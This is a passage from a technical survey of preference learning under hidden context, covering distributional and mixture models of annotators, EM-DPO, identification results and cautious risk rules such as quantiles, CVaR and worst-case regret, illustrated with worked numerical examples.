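In the categorical model, the 1% quantile is the lowest of the ten utilities whenever that category has a probability of at least 1%. The entropy bonus makes this common. If a response's opponents have their probability spread evenly over the ten utilities, the response has to win about 80% of its comparisons before its lowest category falls below 1%, at the bonus strength used in the original study. Responses that win 60% and 75% would therefore both get a 1% quantile of 0, the minimum. The model also can't distinguish a poor response from a catastrophic one once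 both reach the bottom of the scale.

Rare contexts are also hard to distinguish from labelling mistakes. If 2% of labels are misclicks, they outnumber the labels from a context that occurs 1% of the time. A developer can test how much the ranking depends on the form of the model by repeating it with a 5% or 10% quantile, with a weaker entropy bonus, and with the other version of DPL. If these changes reverse the order of two responses, the labels alone do not support either order.

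### Whose contexts the labels cover

Even a perfect estimate would describe only the contexts in which people gave labels. Using it to protect users assumes that those contexts occur among users in similar proportions. If they do, the developer doesn't need to know what the contexts are.

Small differences in these proportions can matter a lot for a cautious policy. Advice about fasting, for example, might be useful to most people and dangerous to anyone with an eating disorder. If 3% of users have one but only 0.5% of annotators do, the 1% quantile falls among the people harmed for users but above them for annotators. A policy that used the correct 1% quantile for annotators would therefore still give the advice. The same problem arises in the Pell Grant example, where the customers are mostly high-income.

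When the hidden context is a labelling criterion, there may be no natural population for the data to match. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the Anthropic dataset as half helpfulness comparisons and half harmlessness comparisons. That split reflects how much of each Anthropic collected, not how often harmlessness matters to users. If Anthropic had collected one harmlessness comparison for every 300 on helpfulness, the 1% quantile of a dangerous response's estimated scores could have stayed high, even though annotators would have judged the response just as harshly.

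Correcting the proportions requires knowing the missing context, and reweighting can't restore a context that never occurred among the annotators. The developer may still be able to tell from the labels that the proportions vary. If the dataset has timestamps or arrived in batches from different suppliers, the developer can compare win rates for similar responses across batches. A clear difference shows that the mix of contexts, or the rate of mistakes, changed during collection, so there is little reason to expect the pooled mix to match the users' mix. Similar win rates are weaker evidence of a match, since every batch may have left out the same people.

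## Inferring separate contexts or annotator types

DPL treats the utilities of different responses as independent, which is how a refusal with a fixed utility can end up with the widest spread. A mixture model avoids this by keeping each context's utilities together. It assumes that there are only $K$ contexts, each with its own utility function $u_k$ and its own share $\eta_k$ of the labels:

$$p(a,b)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\sigma\big(u_k(a)-u_k(b)\big).$$

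The developer has to infer each context's utility function, its share of the data, and which context lies behind each label. If a person's context stays the same from label to label, as their values mostly do, then contexts are annotator types, and all of that person's labels are evidence about their type.

### Expectation-maximisation with ten annotators

Ten annotators each see four dangerous requests and choose between full instructions and a polite refusal for each one. To simplify the arithmetic, we treat the four requests as alike, so each annotator type has a single unknown utility gap between instructions and refusal. Two annotators choose the instructions four times, two choose them three times, three choose them once and three never do. The instructions win 17 of 40 labels (42.5%), so a single Bradley-Terry model would give a gap of −0.30, only a mild preference for refusal.

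Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. We guess that half the annotators are type A, who choose the instructions 60% of the time, and half are type B, who choose them 40% of the time.

The expectation step calculates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. Choosing the instructions three times and the refusal once has probability $0.6^3\times0.4=0.0864$ under type A and $0.4^3\times0.6=0.0384$ under type B. Since the types are equally common so far, an annotator who does this is type A with probability $0.0864/(0.0864+0.0384)=0.69$. The probability is 0.84 for annotators who always chose the instructions, 0.31 for those who did so once and 0.16 for those who never did.

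The maximisation step refits each type to all the labels, weighted by these probabilities. Type A now has a total weight of 4.47 annotators, or 45%. Its weighted labels contain 11.8 choices of instructions out of 17.9, so its rate rises to 66%. Type B has 5.2 out of 22.1, and its rate falls to 24%. The two steps then repeat:

| Round | Share of type A | A chooses instructions | B chooses instructions | Utility gap for A | Utility gap for B |
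|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 60% | 40% | +0.41 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 45% | 66% | 24% | +0.65 | −1.17 |
| 2 | 43% | 79% | 15% | +1.31 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 41% | 85% | 13% | +1.72 | −1.91 |
| Limit | 40% | 87% | 13% | +1.90 | −1.89 |

When EM converges, an annotator who chose instructions three times and refusal once is type A with probability 97%, and the one refusal counts as a slip. EM never lowers the probability of the labels from one round to the next, but it can still get stuck. If both types start with a 50% chance of choosing instructions, every annotator is equally likely to be either type, so both types refit to 42.5% and never separate.

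Without annotator identities, the 40 labels could have come from 40 different people. From the same starting guess, EM now moves to rates of 53% for type A and 33% for type B after one round and then stops, because the mixture already predicts 42.5% exactly. If it starts from 90% and 10% instead, it stops at 87% and 8%, which also fits perfectly but is close to the correct result only because the starting guess was.

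Counting unknowns gives a minimum number of labels per person. With two types, there are three unknowns, which are the share of people in one type and each type's rate of choosing the instructions. With $m$ labels per person, the data supply $m$ independent frequencies, based on how many people chose the instructions never, once, twice and so on. At least three labels per person are therefore necessary for two types, and at least $2K-1$ for $K$ types.

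### EM-DPO

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply the same procedure to language models. Their method, EM-DPO, trains one policy $\pi_k$ for each type. As in ordinary DPO, the policy also serves as a reward model, because a response counts as good to the extent that $\pi_k$ makes it more probable than the reference model does. The probability that type $k$ picks $y$ from a set of responses $Y$ is

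$$P_k(y\mid x,Y)=\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in Y}\pi_k(y'\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

With two responses this is a Bradley-Terry model, and it also covers choices among three or more. If annotator $i$ picked $y_{ij}$ from the set $Y_{ij}$ on prompt $x_{ij}$, the expectation step computes

$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(y_{ij}\mid x_{ij},Y_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(y_{ij}\mid x_{ij},Y_{ij})}.$$

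The maximisation step sets each share $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{i,k}$ over annotators and trains each policy by DPO with annotator $i$'s labels weighted by $\gamma_{i,k}$. A separate step then combines the policies into one that limits the regret of the worst-off type.

The product over $j$ runs over one person's labels, so with binary choices EM-DPO needs several labels known to come from the same person. Dataset creators often already have a record of who gave each label, but anonymous labels do not include it. The method also assumes that the prompts people see do not depend on their type. This assumption is reasonable if the developer assigns prompts at random, but not if annotators write their own, as in Anthropic's dataset.

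Chidambaram and colleagues start from groups found by K-means, a simple clustering algorithm, since identical copies of one model would never separate. They tested EM-DPO on polling questions about politics, religion and economics, with simulated annotators who answered at the rates reported for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of the 1,500 training annotators labelled 32 questions. For each country, the researchers scored whichever of the learned policies suited it best:

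| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO policy | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| K-means groups, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| DPO with the true countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

Averaged over the four countries, EM-DPO picked the preferred answer 73.5% of the time, against 73.0% for a single policy. Even using the annotators' true countries raised this only to 74.0%, so the test left little room for improvement. EM-DPO had a larger average reward margin, 1.38 against 1.03, which measures how strongly a policy favours the preferred answer. A larger margin can come from greater confidence as well as from a better match to people's values. Britain, the smallest group at 15% of annotators, gained the most accuracy over the single policy.

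### Why a third option can identify the types

One way to identify annotator types is to ask each person for several labels. Another is to offer each person three responses, even if they choose only once. Chidambaram and colleagues analyse the second approach for utilities of the form $u(x,y)=\beta^\top\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a known list of features, such as relevance and style, and $\beta$ contains an annotator's weights on those features. The weights vary between people according to an unknown distribution $f$.

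Binary choices do not identify $f$. If half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$, every pair of responses splits 50:50, because $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$. The split would be the same for any other $\beta$, or if everyone were indifferent.

Offering three responses at once can break this tie. Suppose the single feature is caution, which is 1 for a refusal, 0 for harmless background and −1 for full instructions. Half the annotators give caution a weight of 2 and half give it a weight of −2. The cautious half choose the refusal 86.7% of the time, the background 11.7% and the instructions 1.6%. For the other half, the percentages for the refusal and the instructions are swapped. Overall, the background gets 12% of choices and the other two get 44% each, whereas an indifferent population would choose each response a third of the time.

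The general reason is the curvature of the choice probabilities. When responses are nearly equal in utility, the variance of people's weights affects a response's share through a term proportional to $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the share it would get if all were exactly equal. This product is zero for two responses ($p = ½$) and 2/27 for three ($p = ⅓$). Under this linear model, binary choices between sufficiently varied responses can therefore identify the average weights but not the variance, which a cautious developer needs.

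The identification theorem comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. With unlimited annotators who each choose once, the data determine $f$ if all of the following hold:

- Utilities are linear in known features, and each person chooses by the formula that generalises Bradley-Terry to several options.
- The moments $m_l=\int\|\beta\|^l f(\beta)\,d\beta$ are finite and satisfy the Carleman condition, $\sum_{l\ge1} m_l^{-1/l}=\infty$. This rules out some distributions with very heavy tails, but normal, uniform and exponential distributions qualify.
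- The feature vectors of the responses vary over an open set that contains zero.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the prompts and responses they see.
- Each choice is among at least three responses.

For language models, the conditions on features are the hardest to satisfy. Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter to people, and the responses would have to vary in every direction the list covers. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends beyond linear utilities. They also prove that binary choices identify one person's weights if the comparisons differ in enough directions, but the number of comparisons must grow with the number of weights. Even that result assumes the person's choice probabilities are known, but a label records only one choice.

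To test the effect of a third option, they simulated three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite weights. Each simulated user chose once from two or three short self-descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy". With two options, EM-DPO's accuracy on the opposed personalities was 51.5% and 55.0%; with three, it was 58.4% on both. Accuracy on the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training on the true personalities gave 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposed pair, so adding the third option achieved less than a third of the possible gain. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information in each three-way choice, since K-means clustering also gained about 1.5 points on the opposed pair.

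### Variational, Pareto and in-context methods

Poddar and colleagues avoid fixing a number of types in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). One network, the encoder, reads a set of labelled comparisons from one person and outputs a distribution over a short vector $z$, which stands for that person's context. A second network scores responses given $z$. Training makes the scores predict the person's labels, with a penalty for moving the distribution of $z$ away from a fixed starting distribution:

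$$\max\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_i)}\Big[\sum_{(a\succ b)\in D_i}\log\sigma\big(r(a,z)-r(b,z)\big)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $D_i$ is person $i$'s set of labels, $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $p$ is the prior and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Similar people can have similar vectors, so the method suits values that vary continuously. It needs several labels from each person. If each person gives only one binary label, the vector can only help fit the overall share of each label, which a model without $z$ can fit equally well.

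*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Boldi et al., 2024) proposes Pareto-optimal preference learning, which looks for a set of Pareto-optimal reward functions and does not need several labels from one person or any record of group membership. A reward function is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate matches all the same labels and at least one more. The search uses lexicase selection, which puts the labels in random order and discards the candidates that do worst on the first label, then on the second, and so on until the labels can separate few or none of those left. Repeating this with new orders produces a varied set. Boldi and colleagues report that the method beat its baselines in simulated robotics and language-model fine-tuning, among other settings.

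The earlier impossibility results still apply even when fewer records are needed. In the example where two equal groups rank instructions, background and refusal in opposite orders, the anonymous labels include both orderings of every pair. All six rankings are then Pareto-optimal, because each matches one ordering of every pair. If all six are candidates, lexicase selection picks each equally often, so two-thirds of its picks are among the four rankings that no annotator holds. Knowing which labels came from the same person would rule out those four. In practice, features shared across prompts may also rule out some of them.

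Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer to infer a person's utilities without retraining. The transformer takes several labelled comparisons from one person or type and predicts the label of a new pair. The method therefore needs several labels from the same source, including from any new user.

Sun and colleagues argue that binary labels make correct adaptation impossible even with unlimited data, but their proof covers a transformer with one layer of simplified, linear attention. This model can only estimate a person's weights by multiplying a summary of their labels by a fixed matrix. If responses differ in a single feature, always by one unit, the summary for a person with weight $\theta$ is $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. Multiplying by 2.16 gives the correct weight for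 the first person but 2.1 for the second, so the model predicts an 89% chance of a choice that the second person makes 98% of the time. A nonlinear model could invert the formula and recover both weights. The failure therefore comes from the model rather than the binary labels, which is consistent with the proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that enough varied comparisons identify one person's weights. Sun and colleagues correct the bias by adding response times, which carry information about how strongly a person prefers one option.

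### Recovering what all contexts share

A developer who mainly wants to avoid harm may not need to separate the contexts if they all condemn the same things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study agents that take a sequence of actions, called a trajectory, and assume that the reward for each action has two parts:

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a).$$

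Here $s$ is the agent's situation and $a$ its action. The first part varies between people, for example because they want a robot to go to different places. The second is $-K$ for every unsafe action and zero otherwise. (This $K$ is a penalty, not a number of types.)

Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited pooled labels scores every safe trajectory above every unsafe one if

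$$K>2L\max|r_{\text{user}}|,$$

where $L$ is the number of actions in a trajectory. Over 50 actions, each worth between −1 and 1 to a user, the user-specific totals of two trajectories can differ by at most 100. A penalty above 100 therefore outweighs anything an unsafe action could gain. The safe trajectory then ranks higher in every context, so it also has the higher Borda count. This result needs no annotator identities.

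The assumption is strong. In the ten-annotator example, type A usually prefers dangerous instructions to a refusal, so the theorem does not apply to that pair. Pooling can recover dangers that everyone recognises and weighs heavily, but not those that are apparent only in some contexts.

The pooled model also learns the majority's other wishes. Lin and Brown prove that its ranking matches context $z_k$'s ranking completely once that context's share of the data exceeds

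$$\frac{|\mathcal{T}|-1}{N_{\min}+|\mathcal{T}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of trajectories. To find $N_{\min}$, take every pair on which contexts disagree and count the trajectories that $z_k$ ranks between the two; $N_{\min}$ is the smallest count. With 100 trajectories, the threshold is 66% if at least 50 always lie between them and 99% if some disputed pair is adjacent. Below the threshold, the majority may still dominate parts of the ranking.

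Both predictions were tested in simulations where the majority contributed ten times as much data as the others. In one, the majority wanted an agent to stand still and the minority wanted it to run at a speed of 5, but everyone wanted it to stay out of certain areas. In the other, users disagreed about which way a simulated animal should run, but all accepted a speed limit. The learned reward was higher for safe trajectories than for unsafe ones, but it also overrated trajectories that suited the majority. Adding this reward to a new task's reward can therefore push the agent towards the majority's old goal. The result also depends heavily on the weight given to each reward.

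Their alternative learns a set of skills, each a way of acting that suits some users. For a new task, a higher-level policy chooses among the skills to maximise the task reward alone. If all users avoid the same dangers, every skill should avoid them too. This part does need labels grouped by user, because it infers the skills from them with a model similar to that of Poddar and colleagues. Across several simulated environments and a small language-style task, Lin and Brown report far fewer safety violations than with direct optimisation of the task reward, and task performance comparable to agents trained with the true safety signal. The method was also much less sensitive to one annotator supplying most of the data.

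*Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) had already separated a common ranking from each annotator's deviations, and it also modelled annotators' habit of favouring one position on the screen. It labelled as adversarial one annotator whose ranking largely opposed the common one, and recommended removing them. A cautious developer should first find out why that person disagreed, since the only annotator to recognise a danger could produce the same pattern.

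### How many types, and when to prefer a spread

If the dataset links labels to people, a developer can choose the number of types by hiding some of each person's labels and predicting them from the rest. Adding types always helps a model fit its training labels, but it should improve these predictions only when the added types reflect real structure. Average accuracy is a poor guide to rare types, because raising accuracy from 50% to 95% for 1% of annotators adds less than half a point to the average. A developer is more likely to find a small group with unusual concerns by looking at the people whose hidden labels the model predicts worst.

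If a model has too few annotator types, it can hide a danger by grouping people who see the danger with people who have a milder objection. Suppose 10% of annotators consider a response dangerous and choose it 2% of the time, while another 40% mildly dislike it and choose it 45% of the time. If one type contains both groups, its members choose the response 36% of the time on average, which gives a utility gap of −0.56, although the gap for the first group is −3.9. A developer can look for merged types by checking whether people assigned to the same type consistently make opposite choices on similar prompts. If they do, adding a type should separate them, and the new type should reappear when EM starts from different initial guesses.

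The numbering of types is arbitrary, so type 1 in one run may be type 2 in the next. Averaging the two runs by number would then mix opposed values. Matching types by their members or predictions avoids this. A more serious swap can happen within one run if few annotators labelled both of two subjects, such as medicine and politics. The model could then attach the cautious medical preferences to either set of political preferences with almost no loss of fit. The developer can check the connection by looking at the people who labelled both subjects.

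Some apparent types may reflect something other than values, such as a preference for long answers or a habit of clicking on the left. There may also be no stable types to find. Saravanan and colleagues show that if some people answered the same question twice, the developer can measure both how often two people disagree and how often one person changes their answer. The first rate minus the second is exactly half the persistent disagreement $\tau$. In the ten-annotator example, treating the requests as repeats of one question, these rates are 52% and 25%, so $\tau$ is about 0.54. If the two rates were equal, the disagreement would come from inconsistency, and dividing people into types would be a mistake.

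Estimating a spread of scores for each response is safer than assigning annotators to types when labels are anonymous, when most people gave only one or two binary labels, or when the inferred types depend on the algorithm's starting guess. The data do not identify the spread any better than the types, but the spread is a weaker claim, and a policy built on false types would protect groups that do not exist and could neglect real ones. Assigning types to people also fails when their context changes between labels. If the same crowdworkers judge helpfulness in the morning and harmlessness in the afternoon, grouping labels by person mixes the two criteria, so the developer would have to group them by session.

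## Choosing a risk rule and training a policy with it

A risk rule turns the inferred utilities of a response into one number for a policy to maximise. Expected utility is the neutral choice, because it weights each context by how common it is. A cautious rule gives more weight to contexts where the response does badly.

### Five cautious rules

Let $\mu(a)$ and $\sigma(a)$ be the mean and spread of the utility of response $a$ across contexts.

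| Rule | Score for $a$ (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Lower quantile | $Q_\alpha(a)=\inf\{t: P_z(u(a,z)\le t)\ge\alpha\}$ |
| Mean minus a multiple of the spread | $\mu(a)-k\,\sigma(a)$ |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}Q_\tau(a)\,d\tau$ |
| Worst context | $\min_z u(a,z)$ |
| Worst-case regret | $-\max_z\big[\max_b u(b,z)-u(a,z)\big]$ |

A lower quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. Suppose advice on fasting has a value of 1 for 99.5% of annotators and −100 for the 0.5% who have an eating disorder. Its 1% quantile is 1, the same as if it harmed nobody. CVaR averages over the worst fraction of cases. At 1% it is −49.5, because half of the people in the worst 1% are harmed.

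Subtracting a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation from the mean penalises variation above the mean as well as below it. Suppose one response is worth 20 to 20% of people and 0 to everyone else, while another is worth 0 to everyone. The first is never worse than the second, but its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 8, so with $k=1$ it scores −4 and ranks below the second, which scores 0. Quantiles and CVaR avoid this mistake if they are computed from the true distribution. If they are computed from a fitted normal distribution, they can repeat it, because a normal distribution is symmetric.

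Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, write a whole family of rules as

$$\int_0^1 Q_\tau(a)\,dG(\tau),$$

where $G$ rises from 0 to 1 and sets the weight of each part of the distribution. Expected utility has $G(\tau)=\tau$. For CVaR, $G$ rises at a rate of $1/\alpha$ until it reaches 1 at $\tau=\alpha$, and then stays flat. A single quantile would need a $G$ that jumps from 0 to 1 at one point, and the analysis by Zhao and colleagues excludes such jumps.

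The last two rules in the table need a set of contexts with a utility function for each. A mixture model can infer these, but DPL only estimates a separate distribution for each response. If that distribution is a bell curve, it has no worst case, and separate distributions aren't enough to calculate regret, which compares responses within the same context.

### The rules applied to two responses

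Suppose DPL gives response $a$ a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 1.0, and response $b$ a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.3.

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.60 | $a$ |
| Mean minus one spread | 0.00 | 0.30 | $b$ |
| 1% quantile | −1.33 | −0.10 | $b$ |
| 1% CVaR | −1.67 | −0.20 | $b$ |

For a normal distribution, all three cautious scores have the form $\mu-k\sigma$. The 1% quantile uses $k=2.33$ and the 1% CVaR uses $k=2.67$, so the 1% CVaR equals roughly the 0.4% quantile. Response $b$ scores higher whenever $k$ exceeds $0.4/0.7=0.57$, which holds for every quantile below about 28% and for CVaR at every fraction below about 65%.

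With the mean-and-variance model, choosing among these three rules only means choosing $k$. The exact level of caution matters little in this example, since a developer would have to raise the quantile from 1% to 28% to reverse the choice of $b$. A pair whose ranking reverses between 1% and 2% would deserve a closer look.

### From a score to a policy

In RLHF, the developer replaces the reward $r(x,a)$ with the cautious score $R(x,a)$ and keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best policy then has a known form:

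$$\pi^*(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{R(x,a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model produces $a$ and $b$ equally often and $\beta=1$. Training on the means gives a policy that produces $a$, the riskier response, 60% of the time. Training on the 1% quantiles reduces this to 23%. The share stays that high because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce it further but would also let the policy move further towards any response that the reward model scores wrongly.

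DPO has no separate score to replace. Shirali and colleagues describe a workaround for average utility. The developer trains a reward model for each annotator type, averages their scores, relabels the preference pairs using the averages, and runs DPO on the new labels. The same relabelling works with a cautious score in place of the average.

Best-of-$n$ selection requires no policy training. The language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A developer can change the level of caution at any time, but the model has to generate $n$ responses to every prompt. If all $n$ responses are dangerous, the system still returns one of them unless the developer adds a refusal to the list.

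### Ties and jumps in categorical scores

The categorical version of DPL often produces tied 1% quantiles. If one response has a 2% probability of utility 0 and another has a 40% probability, both have a 1% quantile of 0. The 1% CVaR does not break the tie, because the worst 1% of cases have utility 0 for both responses.

Ties make training harder. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the scores of the responses it samples. When every sampled response to a prompt scores 0, the scores give no reason to favour one response over another, and only the penalty moves the policy, back towards the reference model. Differentiating the score directly does not help either, because the derivative of a quantile that changes in steps is zero between the jumps and undefined at them.

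The jumps also make the quantile sensitive to small changes in the model's probability estimates. Suppose a response has utility 0 with a small probability and utility 7/9 otherwise. If the model estimates the small probability at 0.9%, the 1% quantile is 0.78, but at 1.1% it is 0. CVaR falls only from 0.08 to 0 over the same range.

One fix is to spread the lowest category's probability evenly between 0 and 0.1 before taking the quantile, which gives the two tied responses scores of 0.05 and 0.0025. Another is to use a 10% CVaR, which separates them because only a fifth of the worst 10% has utility 0 for the first response, while all of it does for the second. The mean-and-variance model avoids the problem because $\mu-2.33\sigma$ changes smoothly with both outputs.

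### How a policy exploits errors in the spread

A policy that maximises an estimated score favours responses whose scores are too high by mistake. With a cautious score, these include responses whose spread the model underestimates. Suppose 16 candidates have the same mean and a true spread of 1, and the model misjudges each spread independently by about 0.1. The response with the highest estimated 1% quantile has, on average, an estimated spread of 0.82 and a score about 0.41 too high. Errors of the same size in the means would inflate a neutral score by only 0.18. The cautious score is inflated more because it multiplies errors in the spread by $k$.

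*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) gives a general bound on how much such errors can affect estimates of the mean and CVaR. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the estimated probability of falling below any given utility is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, then the mean is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, while CVaR over the worst fraction $\alpha$ can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$. When $\varepsilon$ is half a percentage point, the limit is 0.005 for the mean, 0.05 for a 10% CVaR and 0.5 for a 1% CVaR. A quantile has no such bound because a small change in the probabilities can make it jump.

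Their remedy is to subtract an allowance for estimation error from each policy's risk score and choose the policy with the highest remainder. Where the data contain no evidence about a policy's action, they assign it the lowest possible reward. They prove that the chosen policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ observations, the same rate as for expected reward. But Wan and colleagues assume that the developer observes the rewards. With preference labels, two different sets of spreads can fit even unlimited data equally well, so a valid allowance for error would not shrink to zero.

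DPL makes no such allowance, so it may give an unfamiliar response a narrow spread. Reinforcement learning tends to produce unfamiliar responses as the policy moves away from the text that people labelled. Training several DPL models from different starting weights and using the lowest of their cautious scores would help where the models disagree, but not where they share an error, such as a tendency to assign narrow spreads to vague answers.

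### Identical labels, opposite cautious choices

A deeper problem is that preference labels don't determine how much each response is worth to each person, even when the strength of every preference is estimated perfectly. In the college example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth −1 to the 80% of students with high incomes and 20 to the rest, and leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Every label would be the same if mentioning it were worth 0 to everyone and leaving it out were worth 1 to high-income students and −20 to low-income students. High-income students would still prefer omission by 1, and low-income students would still prefer the information by 20.

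Each cell below gives the score for mentioning the grant, then the score for omitting it. The regret figures are losses, so lower is better.

| Rule | Omission worth 0 to everyone | Information worth 0 to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% quantile | −1, 0: omit | 0, −20: mention |
| 1% CVaR | −1, 0: omit | 0, −20: mention |
| Worst context | −1, 0: omit | 0, −20: mention |
| Mean minus one spread | −5.2, 0: omit | 0, −11.6: mention |
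| Expected utility | 3.2, 0: mention | 0, −3.2: mention |
| Worst-case regret | 1, 20: mention | 1, 20: mention |

The choice reverses under the first four rules, because they compare how well off people are in different contexts. Applying them requires knowing whether a low-income student who never hears of the grant is worse off than a high-income student who has to read about it. Most people would say yes, which favours mentioning the grant. That judgement comes from knowing about students' lives, and preference labels do not contain it.

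When omission has a fixed utility, a cautious rule leaves out the grant, although the example seems to call for mentioning it. This happens because mentioning the grant sometimes scores −1 and omitting it never does. The rule spares high-income students a minor annoyance but withholds information that low-income students need, even though the developer set out to protect people in a minority context.

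DPL does not resolve the ambiguity. Suppose it is trained only on this pair, where 80% of labels favour omission. It can reproduce that 80% by giving omission a mean of 0.84 with almost no spread and the information a mean of 0 with a spread of 1, or by keeping those means and swapping the spreads. In the first fit, the 1% quantiles are 0.84 for omission and −2.33 for the information, so the policy omits the grant. In the second, they are −1.49 and 0, so the policy mentions it. The model's starting weights or its training on other prompts would determine which students the policy protects.

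### The weighted-average theorem

Shirali and colleagues show that this problem affects almost every rule that uses only a response's own utilities. Of these, only weighted sums give the same ranking under every set of utilities that fits the comparisons.

The proof uses the free constant in each type's utilities. Let $\mathbf{r}(a)$ be the list of all types' utilities for response $a$, and let $f$ be the rule that turns the list into a score. Adding a list of constants $\mathbf{c}$, one per type, changes no preference. So $f$ must put $\mathbf{r}(a)+\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{r}(b)+\mathbf{c}$ in the same order whatever $\mathbf{c}$ is. With a rich enough set of responses, they argue, the gap between two scores can depend only on the gap between the utilities:

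$$f(\mathbf{r}(b)+\mathbf{c})-f(\mathbf{r}(a)+\mathbf{c})=\psi\big(\mathbf{r}(b)-\mathbf{r}(a)\big).$$

Setting $\mathbf{c}=-\mathbf{r}(a)$ gives $f(\mathbf{r})=f(\mathbf{0})+\psi(\mathbf{r})$. Putting this back into the equation shows that $\psi(\mathbf{r}+\boldsymbol{\Delta})=\psi(\mathbf{r})+\psi(\boldsymbol{\Delta})$, and any continuous function with this property is linear. Therefore

$$f(\mathbf{r})=w_0+\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

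The argument is slightly overstated, because the exponential of a weighted sum also keeps the order under every shift and isn't a weighted sum. The conclusion about rankings still holds, because the exponential ranks responses exactly as the sum does.

In the college example, the constants +1 for high-income students and −20 for low-income students are enough to rule out the first four rules in the table. The theorem doesn't require equal weights, so a developer who can identify low-income students as a type could count their utilities several times over without making the ranking depend on the constants. Preference data can support this form of caution, but the developer has to decide in advance whom to protect.

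### Regret and its costs

The theorem does not apply to worst-case regret because worst-case regret also depends on the utilities of the other responses. Shirali and colleagues note the same about Borda count.

A drawback of using worst-case regret is that adding a response can change the order of the others. Suppose a third answer urges students to apply early to one college and commit to attending. It is worth 30 to high-income students, who need not compare offers of aid, and −50 to low-income students. The best available utility for high-income students rises from 0 to 30. The worst-case regret is now 31 for mentioning the grant, 30 for omitting it and 70 for the new answer. Adding the new answer therefore makes the policy omit the grant, even though the policy would never give that answer. Expected utility still ranks mentioning the grant above omitting it.

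Comparing regret across groups also requires a common unit of utility. If everyone always chooses what they prefer, the developer could divide all low-income students' utilities by 25 without changing any label. Their gain from the information would fall from 20 to 0.8. Worst-case regret would then be 1 for mentioning the grant and 0.8 for omitting it, so both worst-case regret and expected utility would favour omission, the latter by 0.64. The Bradley-Terry model sets a unit from the randomness in people's choices, assuming that people with equal stakes choose equally consistently. If one group answered hurriedly and so less consistently, it would appear to care less than a careful group with the same stakes.

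Worst-case regret doesn't account for how common a context is, but a developer can make the rule less cautious by averaging regret over the worst 10% or 20% of contexts. Averaging over all contexts gives the same ranking as expected utility, because the policy's choice of response doesn't change the average utility of each context's best response. The developer can therefore adjust the rule from very cautious to neutral by changing the fraction, and no setting depends on the unknown constants.

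EM-DPO combines its type-specific policies by minimising worst-case regret. This is possible because each policy determines its type's utilities up to a constant, which is enough to compute regret. Gölz and colleagues list EM-DPO among methods that optimise the worst-case reward across groups, whereas Shirali and colleagues describe its aim as minimising a form of worst-case regret. The distinction matters because worst-case reward gives opposite answers in the two versions of the college example, while worst-case regret gives the same answer in both.

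A policy can also lower its worst-case regret by choosing randomly between responses. If it mentions the grant in 20 cases out of 21, the average loss is 0.95 for both groups of students, slightly below the 1 that high-income students lose if it always mentions the grant. But one low-income student in 21 would miss the information and lose 20. For serious harms, a developer may prefer to limit the regret of each response instead of the policy's average regret.

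### The case for keeping risk rules

Expected utility only partly meets the theorem's standard, because anonymous binary labels do not determine the ranking by average utility either. Every method in this setting therefore needs further assumptions, and an assumption about the zero point may be easier to defend than one about the shape of a distribution.

For dangerous requests, a polite refusal is a natural zero because it leaves the user roughly where they were, while instructions may lead to injury. A developer can then apply a quantile or CVaR to the difference $u(a,z)-u(\text{refusal},z)$, which does not change when someone adds a constant to every utility in a context. In the earlier example with two sets of instructions and one refusal, this choice would put the spread on the instructions, whereas DPL put it on the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that using the 1% quantile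 made their reward models less likely to prefer jailbroken responses, so DPL seems to place the spread usefully in at least some real data.

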